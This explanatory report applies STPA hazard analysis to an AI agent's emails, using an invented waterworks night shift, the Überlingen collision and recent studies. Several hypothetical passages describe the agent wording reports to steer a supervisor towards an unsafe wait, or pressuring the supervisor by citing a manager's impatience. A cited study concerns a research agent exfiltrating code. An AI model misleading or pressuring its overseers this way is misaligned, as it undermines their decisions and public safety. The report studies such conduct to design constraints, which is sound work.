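# Analysing an AI agent's messages to people as control actions

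## What an analyst needs to know about STPA before starting

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. The analyst lists the commands that each controller (a person, program or organisation) can give, and asks how giving or not giving each command could be unsafe. Engineers use STPA on aircraft, cars and railways. Since 2025 a handful of researchers have also applied it to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans its own steps and acts through tools such as a code editor or an email account.

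STPA suits a valve well because a valve command has only a few settings, which an analyst can take one by one. An AI agent's messages to people are harder to analyse. An email can control a plant much as a valve command does, because somebody reads it and acts on it, but there is no limit to what an email can contain. What it means to check every way in which "providing" an email could be unsafe depends on exactly which questions an analyst using STPA must ask about a command.

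### Losses, hazards and the control loop

The usual guide to STPA is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). The method is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older techniques such as fault tree analysis divide a system into components and look for the one whose failure sets off the accident. That works for a corroded tank, but it works badly when every component does what its designers specified, as on the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through very sensitive sensors on the legs. Unfolding the legs also triggered those sensors. Nobody had written this into the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

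Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older techniques found, and many more, at lower cost. They are promoting their own method and cite workshop presentations as evidence, so it seems fair to discount the claim somewhat. The more modest case for using STPA on messages is that it handles people and software in the same terms as machinery and can find accident scenarios in which nothing breaks.

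An STPA analysis has four steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies the unsafe control actions, and then uses loss scenarios to explain how each of these actions could occur. The analyst can return to earlier steps, for example to add a hazard found in the third step to the list from the first.

A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that, together with worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. Designers can influence a hazard, but a loss may also depend on conditions they cannot control. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot choose the wind or move the nearby town, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard and the deaths downwind are the loss. "Brake failure" is not a hazard, because it names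 one possible cause and would lead the analyst to overlook others. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards and never using the word "unsafe" in one, because the hazards define "unsafe" for the rest of the analysis. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For example, if the hazard is that aircraft come too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance.

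The control structure is a diagram of who controls what, built from loops. In each loop, a controller sends control actions (commands or other purposeful influences) to a process or another controller, and feedback about the process comes back. The controller has a process model, which is what it believes about the process and its surroundings, and a control algorithm, which is the decision rule that turns those beliefs into control actions. In a person, the process model is the mental model, and the control algorithm consists of procedures, training and habit.

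An arrow from one box to another means only that a command can travel that way. It does not mean that the receiver will obey, which is just as well for anyone who wants to put a human reader of emails into the diagram. (Telling a control action from a piece of feedback takes some care when both arrive as text.)

### Four ways to be unsafe

A control action counts as an unsafe control action (UCA) if giving it, or failing to give it, in some specific context would bring about a hazard when the surroundings are at their worst. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the idea with an aircraft's brake system control unit, whose Autobrake function applies the wheel brakes automatically when the aircraft lands or the crew abandons a takeoff. One command, "brake", can go wrong in four ways:

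| Type of unsafe control action | What the brake controller does |
|---|---|
| Not providing the action leads to a hazard | Autobrake does not brake after landing, though the crew has armed it |
| Providing the action leads to a hazard | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Providing it too early, too late or in the wrong order | Autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

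The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. If the designers replace continuous braking with separate "start" and "stop" commands, braking that ends too soon becomes a "stop" command given too early. Leveson and Thomas say there is no fifth type. They allow a command to include parameters, such as how hard to brake.

Each UCA takes a set form with five parts. For the takeoff case they are:

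- **Source:** the Autobrake function of the brake control unit
- **Type:** provides
- **Control action:** the brake command
- **Context:** during a normal takeoff
- **Link to hazard:** H-4.3, deceleration after the V1 point during takeoff (V1 is the speed past which the crew should carry on and take off)

Braking is dangerous only in some contexts, so the analyst has to name the condition that makes this useful command harmful. It must be the actual condition, not the controller's belief about it. "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a correct UCA. "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes that the aircraft is landing" is not, because the wrong belief is a cause of the unsafe action, and the analyst identifies causes in the fourth step. The correct version converts directly into a constraint on the controller, "Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff." The incorrect version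 becomes an instruction not to act on mistaken beliefs, which no controller can follow because it can't tell which of its beliefs are mistaken.

STPA is also a worst-case method. The UCA stays on the list even though a pilot might notice the braking at once, switch the unit off and take off safely. It stays even if the aircraft has an independent backup, because the backup may not work and because nobody would design the first system to misbehave just because a second one exists. Likewise, the assumption that a supervisor would have checked is no reason to leave an email out of the analysis.

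In the fourth step, the analyst identifies loss scenarios, some of which explain how a controller came to give an unsafe command. The controller may have broken down, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may have sent it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. A process model can be wrong because the feedback is incorrect, because the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, because the feedback arrives late or never, or because the design doesn't provide it. In one of the Handbook's scenarios for Autobrake, the controller misreads its feedback. While the anti-skid function is working, the measured wheel speed can momentarily drop to zero. The controller takes this to mean that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake, although the aircraft is still rolling down the runway.

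In other loss scenarios, a correct command never takes effect. Airliners have thrust reversers that slow them after touchdown, and software blocks the reversers unless signs such as wheel speed indicate that the aircraft is on the ground. In one accident that Leveson and Thomas describe, the wheels slid on a wet runway, so the software did not detect the landing and the pilots could not activate the reversers. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

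### A waterworks at night

The following plant is invented, along with its staff, its pumps and its AI agent. Only the chlorine limit is real.

A small waterworks takes river water, filters it, adds chlorine and sends it into the town's mains. A duty pump doses the chlorine, and a standby pump can take over. One supervisor is on shift at night and has plenty of other equipment to look after. An AI agent reads the sensors and writes to the supervisor by email and chat, but it cannot operate the pumps. The supervisor could open the sensor screens but on most nights relies on the agent's messages.

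Some chlorine, called the residual, has to remain in the water after treatment to protect it in the pipes. The US federal regulation *§ 141.72 Disinfection* (eCFR) does not allow the residual in water entering the distribution system to be below 0.2 milligrams per litre (mg/L) for more than four hours. This limit applies to plants that draw on surface water or on groundwater under the direct influence of surface water. Plants that do not filter must also have either backup disinfection equipment or an automatic shut-off that stops delivery when the residual falls below 0.2 mg/L. The invented plant filters its water, so that requirement does not apply to it, and it has no shut-off to stop delivery to the town when a pump is failing.

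The losses are that people fall ill from the water (L-1) and that the plant breaches its disinfection duty (L-2). The hazard, H-1, is that water enters the mains with a residual below 0.2 mg/L. H-1 omits the four hours after which the plant breaks the rule, because a hazard only has to lead to a loss in the worst conditions, and the worst condition here is contaminated water in the first of those hours.

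The supervisor has three options, and the right one depends on whether the duty pump is failing, whether the standby pump is ready, and whether demand for water is high.

| Decision | Unsafe when | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The duty pump is failing and demand is high | A weak pump can dose a slow flow adequately but not a heavy one |
| Switch to the standby pump | The standby is not ready | The duty pump stops and nothing replaces it |
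| Call out an engineer | Never | The engineer arrives in time with portable dosing equipment, but the visit is expensive |

There are eight combinations of whether the duty pump is failing, whether demand is high and whether the standby is ready. Waiting is unsafe in two of them, and switching to the standby is unsafe in four. If the duty pump is failing, demand is high and the standby is not ready, both are unsafe, and the only safe option is to call out an engineer. Calling one out every night would be safe, but the waterworks would soon stop paying for it.

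To build the loop, an analyst can follow an exercise that Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, wrote for a workshop on software outages. Participants read a description of the work and pick out the controlled process, the controller, the control actions and the feedback before they draw anything. At the waterworks the controlled process is the chlorine dosing. The supervisor is its controller, with two control actions, switching pumps and calling out an engineer. Waiting is the absence of both. In the five-part form, the supervisor's unsafe control actions come out as:

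- The night supervisor does not provide a pump switch or a call-out while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1].
- The night supervisor provides a pump switch while the standby pump is not ready [H-1].

Suppose the supervisor also has a sensible decision rule. If the duty pump is failing and the standby is ready, switch. If the duty pump is failing, the standby is not ready and demand is high, call out the engineer. Otherwise wait. This rule never leads to an option the table lists as unsafe, as long as the supervisor has the three facts right. An unsafe decision therefore requires a wrong belief about one of the facts, or something that moves the supervisor off the rule. On most nights the supervisor's beliefs come from the agent's messages, and those messages might also move the supervisor off the rule.

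For the agent, the UCA "The agent does not provide an email while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1]" works, and so does a version in which the email comes too late. The second type of UCA, in which the agent does provide the action, is harder to write. "The agent provides an email while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1]" has all five parts but is useless as a UCA, because an email in that context may be what prevents the hazard. Whether it does depends on the wording. One email might report the failing pump plainly and add that the standby is not ready. Another might mention a small dip in flow and end with a reassuring line about the residual, which is still normal for now. In the five-part form, both are the same action in the same context. The wording of an email also has no scale like that of a braking level, which can be too low or too high.

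### STPA on AI systems so far

Published applications of STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly looked at actions other than messages to people. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed how an AI company's internal research agent might smuggle out the company's code, and found causes that a less structured analysis may miss. He started from a safety case in the field of AI control, where "control" means safeguards meant to hold even if the model is trying to get round them, a narrower meaning than in STPA. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote AI-specific prompts for STPA's fourth step, to help analysts find reasons why people might lose control of a system that contains AI.

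In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) model a coding agent inside a generic AI developer. In their table of unsafe control actions, the agent has two actions, writing code and running shell commands, and neither is addressed to a person. But the agent also writes an explanation of its changes, which a human reviewer reads before or alongside the code. Using a different method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks at how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to trouble, they found that the explanation anchors the reviewer, who ends up confirming what the agent says it intended instead of judging the code independently. They did not list the explanation as an action in their STPA, so they never checked it against the four types of unsafe control action. This is one team's modelling choice,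 and they say other analysts would plausibly draw the control structure differently. Still, it suggests that messages are easily left out of the analysis when an agent also takes more tangible actions.

Two other studies include email. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analyses, and lists emailing a report with unresolved validation errors as one hazard. The five-part form works easily here because the danger lies in the context, so the analyst need not look at the wording. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) examine the content of emails in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for its user's appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, and gives the reason in its email to colleagues. Using an adapted version of STPA, they derive a requirement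 that such emails contain only essential details of the event, and no private information unless the user has authorised it. This limits what colleagues learn about the user, but would not catch an email that disclosed nothing private and led a colleague to the wrong decision.

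## Deciding whether a message is a control action

So far, this report has treated the waterworks agent's email like a brake command in an STPA analysis, as something the agent provides or fails to provide. This assumes that the email is a control action, but many messages are not. Leveson and Thomas sort the arrows in a control structure into control actions, feedback, and other information that passes between parts of the system. Control actions point down the diagram and feedback points up, so a box's height shows whom it has authority over.

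How the analyst labels a message determines how they examine it, because the third step of STPA covers only control actions. If they label an email as feedback, it gets no row in the table of unsafe control actions. It comes up only in the fourth step, as a possible cause of someone else's unsafe action.

### Purpose, supervision and authority

Leveson and Thomas give several signs of control. A controller acts to reach a goal, whereas a component can give feedback without being aware of any goal. Control usually involves supervision, which means watching a lower-level entity, having better information or ability to judge what it does, and stepping in when necessary. Control is also associated with authority.

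Influencing the recipient is not enough to make a message a control action. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to switch on a fan, but the reading is still feedback. Similarly, when a pilot declares an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but the declaration counts as feedback because pilots have no authority over air traffic control and do not manage the airspace.

Air traffic control also shows that words alone can be control actions. Air traffic controllers can't physically move an aircraft, so they give instructions and clearances (permissions to proceed, usually with conditions) over the radio. Pilots generally have to comply, though they may refuse when the safety of the flight requires it. Leveson and Thomas treat these spoken instructions the same way they treat a signal to a valve. Unlike email writers, air traffic controllers have the advantage of a largely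 fixed set of phrases.

When the agent at the waterworks tells the supervisor that the residual is 0.5 mg/L, the message is clearly feedback, because the agent is reporting to someone with authority over it. Suppose the plant also lets the agent book routine work with an outside contractor who maintains the pumps. "Please overhaul the standby pump on Tuesday" is just as clearly a control action, because the agent has a goal and the contractor has agreed to take its bookings.

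### The disputed case of a recommendation

"I recommend waiting until the day shift" is harder to classify. The argument for calling it feedback is that the supervisor has authority over the agent and can ignore the recommendation, while the agent neither oversees the supervisor nor corrects decisions it disagrees with. The recommendation may well trigger a response, but so does the temperature reading.

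*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) provides a precedent for this reading. In one example, software that directs a fleet of uncrewed aircraft proposes courses of action to a human operator, who approves them. The unsafe control action is the operator approving a plan after it has stopped serving the mission. The paper then treats the software's proposals as a cause of the late approval, because the software revises them so often that the operator never finishes reviewing them.

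The argument for calling a recommendation a control action starts from its purpose. The agent recommends waiting in order to get the supervisor to wait, whereas a thermometer has no such aim. The supervisor's freedom to refuse does not rule this out, since control does not imply obedience. Leveson and Thomas also accept indirect forms of control, such as managers assigning priorities. On most nights, the agent has better information than the supervisor. The argument is weakest on authority, which the supervisor holds, although that authority may be mostly formal if the supervisor has accepted every recommendation for six months.

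A mid-air collision shows what can happen when nobody has decided how much authority a message like this has. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance devices on the two aircraft, which exchange signals to select opposite manoeuvres, sounded "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the device, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

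The device's output is called a resolution advisory, which sounds like a recommendation, but the Boeing's crew treated it as an order. German investigators found that the rules for using the device alongside air traffic control were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules later made explicit that pilots should follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction. The controller in Zurich could not see the advisories on his screen, and he did not take in the Boeing crew's radio call that they were descending because of one.

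An analyst who had classified the advisory as information for the crew would have had little reason to compare it with the controller's instruction. If both are classified as control actions, the diagram shows two sources of commands to one aircraft and no way for either to detect a conflict. Leveson and Thomas say this is one of the flaws a control structure can expose. The comparison with the waterworks is limited because a crew has seconds to act on an advisory and trains to follow it, while the supervisor usually has time to open the sensor screens.

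Under a strict reading of the Handbook's tests, a recommendation is better labelled as feedback, because authority determines the vertical order of the diagram and the supervisor has authority over the agent. Those tests are meant to get the hierarchy right, but someone analysing messages also needs to know whether the label leads to the right questions.

### What a wrong label costs

Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that confusing control with feedback rarely has much effect on the results. An analyst who mistakes a control action for feedback will not consider in the third step what happens when it is missing or late. But the analyst will consider this in the fourth step, when asking how missing or late feedback could cause an unsafe action.

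This is true of many faults in a message. The agent's email about the failing pump might never arrive, arrive after demand has risen, or give the wrong flow, and the fourth step has a prompt for each of these faults. It also has prompts for an email that the supervisor ignores while busy with another task, and for readings that are correct but misleading, like the zero wheel speed in the Autobrake scenario.

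Pressure can change a supervisor's decision even when all their beliefs about the plant are correct. Suppose the supervisor knows that the duty pump is failing, demand is high and the standby is not ready. The decision rule says to call out the engineer. The agent then emails the supervisor that the manager is tired of call-outs, and the supervisor waits. The prompts about feedback would not lead an analyst to the email, because the supervisor has no false beliefs about the plant. An analyst might still think of the email when considering flaws in the supervisor's control algorithm, but nothing under that heading refers to incoming messages. If the email is a control action, the prompt about unsafe commands from other controllers covers it.

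The loss scenarios published by Carlucci and colleagues fit this pattern. In their model of a coding agent, anything the agent tells people can be represented only as feedback. They had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and condensed them into 35 general types. Feedback in these types can be missing, delayed, fabricated, out of date, ambiguous or buried in routine data. None of the 35 describes a message that pressures someone who already has the facts right. The closest describes a controller who knows the safe action but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it, and it involves no message. Carlucci and colleagues warn that using a language model can skew which scenarios get considered, so this gap is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if the prompts about feedback do not cover pressure.

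A report worded to steer the decision falls somewhere in between. "Flow dipped slightly overnight and the residual remains normal" can be true and still lead the supervisor to wait. The prompt about correct but misleading readings should catch it, but that prompt treats the source as a sensor that measures the wrong thing, for which the obvious remedy is a second sensor or better training for whoever reads it. If the agent chose its words to get a particular decision, the remedy is to constrain what it may write, and an analyst reaches that constraint much sooner by starting from an unsafe control action by the agent.

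The reassurance also depends on who receives the message, because the fourth step works backwards from the receiver's own unsafe control actions. If an email goes to someone who has no control actions in the diagram, such as a contractor copied in for information, the step has no starting point, and the analysis misses any mislabelled instructions to that person.

### How published analyses label text

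Two 2026 STPA papers on AI tools label text in opposite ways. The table by Carlucci and colleagues lists the engineer's chat commands to the coding agent as control actions, with unsafe versions such as a command that comes before the agent has finished processing. It does not list the agent's replies in the same chat as control actions. When the agent misleads people, this appears only as a reason why the engineer or the safety team failed to step in.

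*Who Analyses the Analyser?* counts far more text as control. The control actions in its analysis of a hazard-analysis tool include flagging validation errors and reporting disagreement between models, which the Handbook's tests would probably class as feedback to the engineer. Distributing the report is also a control action, and software can enforce the resulting constraint. While validation errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or send an email unless the engineer enters a justification, which goes into the record. It always saves a plain copy for the engineer, who needs to read a faulty analysis to repair it. The same text is therefore harmless to one receiver and unsafe to send to another, which a single label for the text would miss.

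Some messages fit neither label because neither party has authority over the other, as when two pilots divide up a task or two AI agents share a job. Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) adds steps to STPA for controllers whose decisions depend on each other. Its guidance is based on four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination needs. This extension, STPA-Coordination, has a counterpart for investigating accidents. Johnson used it to analyse a 2003 friendly-fire incident in Iraq involving a Patriot missile, and by his own comparison it identified influences that the official reports had not.

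Kopeikin and colleagues draw such messages as their own type of arrow, "lateral coordination", distinct from control and feedback. One of their diagrams shows two aircraft with ACAS X, a newer family of collision-avoidance systems, and labels the signals between their devices as lateral coordination. At Überlingen, the devices did coordinate and selected opposite manoeuvres. The conflict was between a device and a person who had no link to it.

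Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* developed this into a method called STPA-Teaming, which looks for unsafe combinations of controllers' actions instead of taking controllers one at a time. Two controllers who can each take two actions have sixteen possible combinations, and the analyst asks when each would be unsafe. Suppose the waterworks agent sends one email to both the supervisor and the on-call engineer. The supervisor assumes that the engineer will come, and the engineer assumes that the supervisor will phone if it matters. Ordinary STPA would record that the supervisor did nothing. In STPA-Teaming, the analyst would consider the combination in which neither acts, and ask how one email could have left each of them relying on the other.

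Receivers can also misjudge whether a message is a control action. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, applied STPA-Coordination to a five-day Norwegian course for drone operators. A mission operator and a vehicle operator ran up to three drones between them and swapped roles. They sometimes misread whether a message was an order or a remark from a colleague, particularly around the swaps, and this confusion delayed tasks. Stensrud and colleagues distinguish information ("Drone 2 low battery"), commands ("Track vehicle") and the coordination needed during a role swap or an emergency landing. They recommend interface cues that show operators which messages carry authority. They do not report how often the confusion occurred.

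### Splitting an email into acts

One email can hold a report, an order and a request for patience, so a single label for the whole email will often be wrong for part of it. In *Use of STPA for Analyzing Information Flows in Distributed Autonomous Systems*, McDermott and Folds (2024) analyse a chief executive's instruction to find candidates for a senior job. They separate the order from its purpose, its intended end state and what they call expressives, such as the urgency and the point that he will make the final choice. They then ask whether each piece of information in a system is feedback, a control action, a controlled process or some other input or output.

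The philosopher John Searle provides a more general way to split a message. In the 1970s he sorted utterances into five classes by what the speaker does in making them. Someone who asserts vouches that something is true, someone who directs tries to get the hearer to do something, someone who promises commits to an action, and someone who expresses conveys a feeling, as in an apology. The fifth class is declarations, which change a state of affairs by being uttered, such as "you're fired". If the plant's software clears an alarm whenever the agent writes that the alarm is closed, the agent's message is a declaration and clearly a control action.

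Searle put advice in the same class as orders because both aim to get the hearer to act, and he treated the speaker's status as a separate matter. Knowing that a message belongs to this class therefore doesn't settle whether it is a control action. Such a message is a control action when the agent sends it to a contractor who takes its bookings, but whether it is one when sent to the supervisor is disputed.

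The procedure has four steps:

1. List everyone and everything that will read the message, including people copied in and other AI agents.
2. Split the message into acts. If one sentence does two things, list both.
3. For each act and each receiver, choose a label: control action, feedback or other information (which here includes coordination between equals).
4. Where the label is in doubt, analyse the act both ways.

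At 2:10 a.m., the waterworks agent sends the supervisor a six-sentence email and copies in the contractor. A second AI agent, which keeps the maintenance calendar and the on-call rota, reads everything that arrives in the shared mailbox.

| Sentence | Act | For the supervisor | For the contractor | For the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Flow from the duty pump has dropped 6% since midnight." | Asserting | Feedback | Information | Information |
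| "The standby pump is ready." | Asserting, perhaps directing | In doubt | Information | Information |
| "I recommend waiting until the day shift." | Directing | In doubt | Information | In doubt |
| "I will check again at 03:00 and write if it gets worse." | Promising | Feedback | Information | Information |
| "Contractor: please start the standby overhaul at 06:00." | Directing | Feedback | Control action | In doubt |
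| "Sorry to trouble you again tonight." | Expressing | In doubt | Information | Information |

The order to the contractor goes directly into the third step: "The agent provides an overhaul order for the standby pump while the duty pump is failing [H-1]." An overhaul puts the standby out of action. In the worst case, the supervisor switches to it at half past six, having read in the second sentence of the agent's email that it is ready. The fifth sentence of the same email reported the order as feedback, but the supervisor read it four hours earlier and may have forgotten it.

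The promise is feedback about what the agent itself will do. Leveson and Thomas point out that a controller may assume a default value when feedback does not arrive. Here the agent has supplied the default, so if its 03:00 check never runs, the supervisor will take the silence to mean that the flow is no worse.

The recommendation to wait needs to be analysed both as feedback and as a control action. As feedback, it is a possible cause of the supervisor's failure to switch pumps or call out the engineer, and in the fourth step the analyst checks whether it came late, was based on old readings or went unread. As a control action, it produces this statement: "The agent provides a recommendation to wait while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1]." Unlike "The agent provides an email", this can be checked against the table of decisions, because a recommendation names one of the supervisor's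 three options and the table already lists when each is unsafe. The analyst can also easily invert it into a constraint on the agent. Both analyses cover timing, and the analyst can merge the duplicates.

The recommendation also reaches the calendar agent, although it wasn't addressed to that agent. By the Handbook's tests, it is only information there, because the agent that wrote it had no purpose concerning the calendar. But software that acts on any text it reads may take "waiting until the day shift" as grounds to release the on-call engineer until morning, leaving nobody to call on a night when calling out the engineer is the only safe option. Analysts can find this hazard by treating the sentence as a control action towards the calendar agent, but would miss it if they classed the sentence as information.

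Assigning eighteen labels to one short email is a lot of work, so an analyst would do it once for each kind of email the agent sends. Two analysts would still split some sentences differently, but this matters less because a doubtful act gets both analyses anyway. The apology is hard to analyse either way. As feedback, it contains no facts about the plant that could be wrong, missing or late. As a control action, it can have a source, a type and a context, but the analyst cannot link it to the hazard without first asking whether an apology makes a tired supervisor less willing to get up and look at the pump.

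## Reducing unlimited content to a finite set of cases

The recommendation to wait names one of the supervisor's three options, but most of what an agent writes names none of them. "Flow has dipped slightly" and "The duty pump may not cope with the morning peak" can describe the same pump on the same night, yet the supervisor may ignore the first and call out an engineer after reading the second. To cover "the agent provides an email", an analyst has to account for every wording the agent might produce, which means treating very large groups of wordings as single cases.

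### What the four types settle

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of UCA "provably complete". They don't print a proof, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. In any context, a controller either gives a command or does not. If it gives an unsafe command, then either no timing would have made the command safe in that context, or it came at the wrong time, or it lasted for the wrong length of time. These cases cover every possibility, for an email as much as for a brake command.

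The list took its present form only in 2011. Thomas (2013), who co-wrote the Handbook, explains in his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, that early applications of STPA left out commands applied for too long. A more systematic procedure then revealed hazardous actions that analysts had missed.

Even with a complete list of types, the analyst does not know which emails are unsafe to send. Leveson and Thomas split "providing" further into three cases. In some contexts the command is never safe, such as braking during a normal takeoff. In others the command is right but its strength is wrong, such as weak braking after landing. In others the direction is wrong, such as braking one side harder so that the aircraft turns. The last two cases apply only to commands with a parameter, meaning a setting that goes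 with the command.

An email's parameter is its text, and the Handbook's rules let an analyst mention parameters in the context of a UCA, so the analyst can already record the content there. But text has no scale of strength, as a braking level does, and no opposite direction. Other checklists don't divide content more finely. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a study of STPA for systems with machine-learning components, uses six prompts. Five concern absence, timing, order or duration, and the other, "incorrect", has to cover everything that could be wrong with an email's content.

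The number of possible emails is finite, but far too large for anyone to go through them all. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 choices at each position in a 500-token email, which makes 50,000^500, or about 10^2349, possible emails. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens make sense at each position, there are still 10^500.

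Emails are hard to reduce to a finite set of cases partly because they have no useful order. A braking level can also take infinitely many values, but analysts can handle them because they are ordered. If half braking is too weak to stop the aircraft, so is every weaker level. With emails, adding "not" to "the standby pump is ready" can change what the supervisor does, so the safety of one email is little evidence that an almost identical one is safe.

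### Thomas's formal definition

Thomas's thesis gives unsafe control actions, which he calls hazardous control actions, an exact mathematical form. Each one is a group of four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- **SC** is the source controller, the person or program that can give the command.
- **T** is the type, either Provided or Not Provided.
- **CA** is the control action.
- **Co** is the context in which the controller gives the command or fails to.

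If an automatic controller opens a train's doors while the train is moving, the four elements are the door controller, the type "Provided", the open-door command, and the context "train is moving". There are only two types because Thomas moves timing into the context or into extra columns of the table. For example, "The space station's robotic arm captures the vehicle too early" becomes "captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on", which gives engineers a specific condition to design against.

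The context is a set of conditions, each pairing a different variable with one of its values, such as train motion with "moving". The variables are those that matter to the hazards, and they also make up the controller's process model. For example, the hazard "doors open while the train is moving or not in a station" yields the variables train motion and train position.

Given the hazards, controllers, control actions, variables and values, a program can use this structure to generate every combination that meets all but one condition of the definition. The last condition is that the combination can cause a hazard, which engineers usually have to judge. Thomas describes this as a trimming exercise, because the list already contains every hazardous combination and the engineers only remove the harmless ones. He adds that the method still depends on the analyst to think of the right variables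 and values.

At the waterworks, the variables are the three facts in the table of decisions, and their eight combinations are the contexts. If "email the supervisor" is one control action, the program produces sixteen rows, eight Provided and eight Not Provided. Engineers can reduce the Not Provided rows to the two in which waiting is unsafe, because a supervisor who hears nothing waits. They can't reduce the Provided rows, because whether the email is harmful depends on what it says. If every possible email counts as a separate control action, each row has a definite answer, but there are about 10^2350 rows.

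Thomas's thesis has advice that may help with this problem. He advises analysts to describe a command, at first, with only enough detail to tell whether it will violate a safety constraint. He treats variables the same way. A train's speed has infinitely many values, but for the doors it matters only whether the speed is zero. Analysts of emails would likewise need to work out how much they must know about an email before the rows have definite answers.

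This kind of formality has drawbacks as well as benefits. Ten years after the thesis, Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, used the same four elements as an example of rigour and asked whether STPA's fourth step could be more like them. He then built and tested a formal version of that step. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, reports that the formal version makes results more repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but adds steps and rules and takes longer to teach. The same trade-off probably applies to a formal treatment of messages.

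### Grouping messages by the decision they lead to

The extension to messages is this report's own, not Thomas's. Let c be the true state of the plant, b the supervisor's beliefs before the email arrives, and m the email. Reading m updates the supervisor's beliefs from b to u(b, m). The supervisor then applies a decision rule d, which gives the decision d(u(b, m)). The email m is unsafe in state c if that decision is unsafe in c.

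Two emails belong to the same class if they lead to the same decision. The rule gives exactly one decision for each set of beliefs, so every possible email falls into exactly one class, and there are never more classes than decisions. With three decisions, the 10^2349 emails fall into at most three classes, however long the emails are.

The beliefs in b must cover more than the pumps. The email about the manager's impatience with call-outs changes what the supervisor expects to happen after another call-out, and the rule d may depend on that expectation. If d depends only on the three facts about the plant, the analysis will find no unsafe emails of this kind.

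Splitting the reader into an update and a decision has a precedent in *Engineering for Humans* (2016), a set of slides from a collaboration between General Motors and MIT on automated parking. The slides divide a human controller into one part that updates the process model and another that devises control actions. Leveson and Thomas recognise the same two functions but deliberately keep them together, because the functions affect each other and separating them can hide this. For example, a tired supervisor who would rather not get up may read "dipped slightly" as good news, so the decision they prefer shapes the belief it should be based on. This interaction hardly matters for the three classes, which depend only on the final decision, but it matters more for any division that tracks beliefs separately.

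The three classes and eight states give 24 cells. In six of them the decision is unsafe, as the table of decisions already showed, and two rules describe all six:

- The agent provides an email that leads the supervisor to wait while the duty pump is failing and demand is high [H-1].
- The agent provides an email that leads the supervisor to switch pumps while the standby is not ready [H-1].

Each rule omits a variable that makes no difference. Thomas shortens his tables the same way, with "doesn't matter" entries. In his door example, the single row "train is moving" replaces eight contexts. The statements above mention an outcome, the supervisor's decision, which the Handbook's rules allow because the statements also include the context.

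Thomas also gives a check for contradictions. He writes HP(H, SC, CA, Co) when providing the action in that context causes hazard H, and HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) when not providing it does. A sound design must satisfy, for all hazards H1 and H2,

HP(H1, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H2, SC, CA, Co).

If action and inaction are both hazardous in the same context, no rule for the controller can be safe, and the design has to change. In the door example, this happens during an emergency on a moving train, when opening the doors and keeping them shut both endanger the passengers. One remedy is to add a passage to the next carriage.

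The same idea applies to the supervisor's options. As long as an engineer is available, a safe email is possible in every state. But if the calendar agent has released the on-call engineer, the supervisor has no safe decision left when the duty pump is failing, demand is high and the standby is not ready, however the email is worded. An analyst who finds such a state should fix the rota instead of continuing to work on the emails.

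### A finer division by what the email contains

Three classes are few enough to check by hand, but they are defined by an effect on a person. A developer who receives the constraint "do not lead the supervisor to wait" still doesn't know what the agent may write. A finer division describes the text itself. The email can state each of the three facts correctly, state it incorrectly or omit it, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. It can also urge one of the three decisions or none, which gives four options. That makes 27 × 4 = 108 classes in each state, and 864 cells over the eight states.

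With k yes-or-no facts and n decisions, the finer division has 6^k × (n + 1) cells, so each additional fact multiplies the size of the table by six. Six facts and three decisions give 186,624 cells. A computer can fill in a large table by applying simple rules, and Thomas reports tables with hundreds of rows that needed only a few. Here the two rules about waiting and switching determine every cell once the analyst has specified how the supervisor updates and decides. Agreeing on that specification and turning the unsafe classes into constraints take more work than filling in the table.

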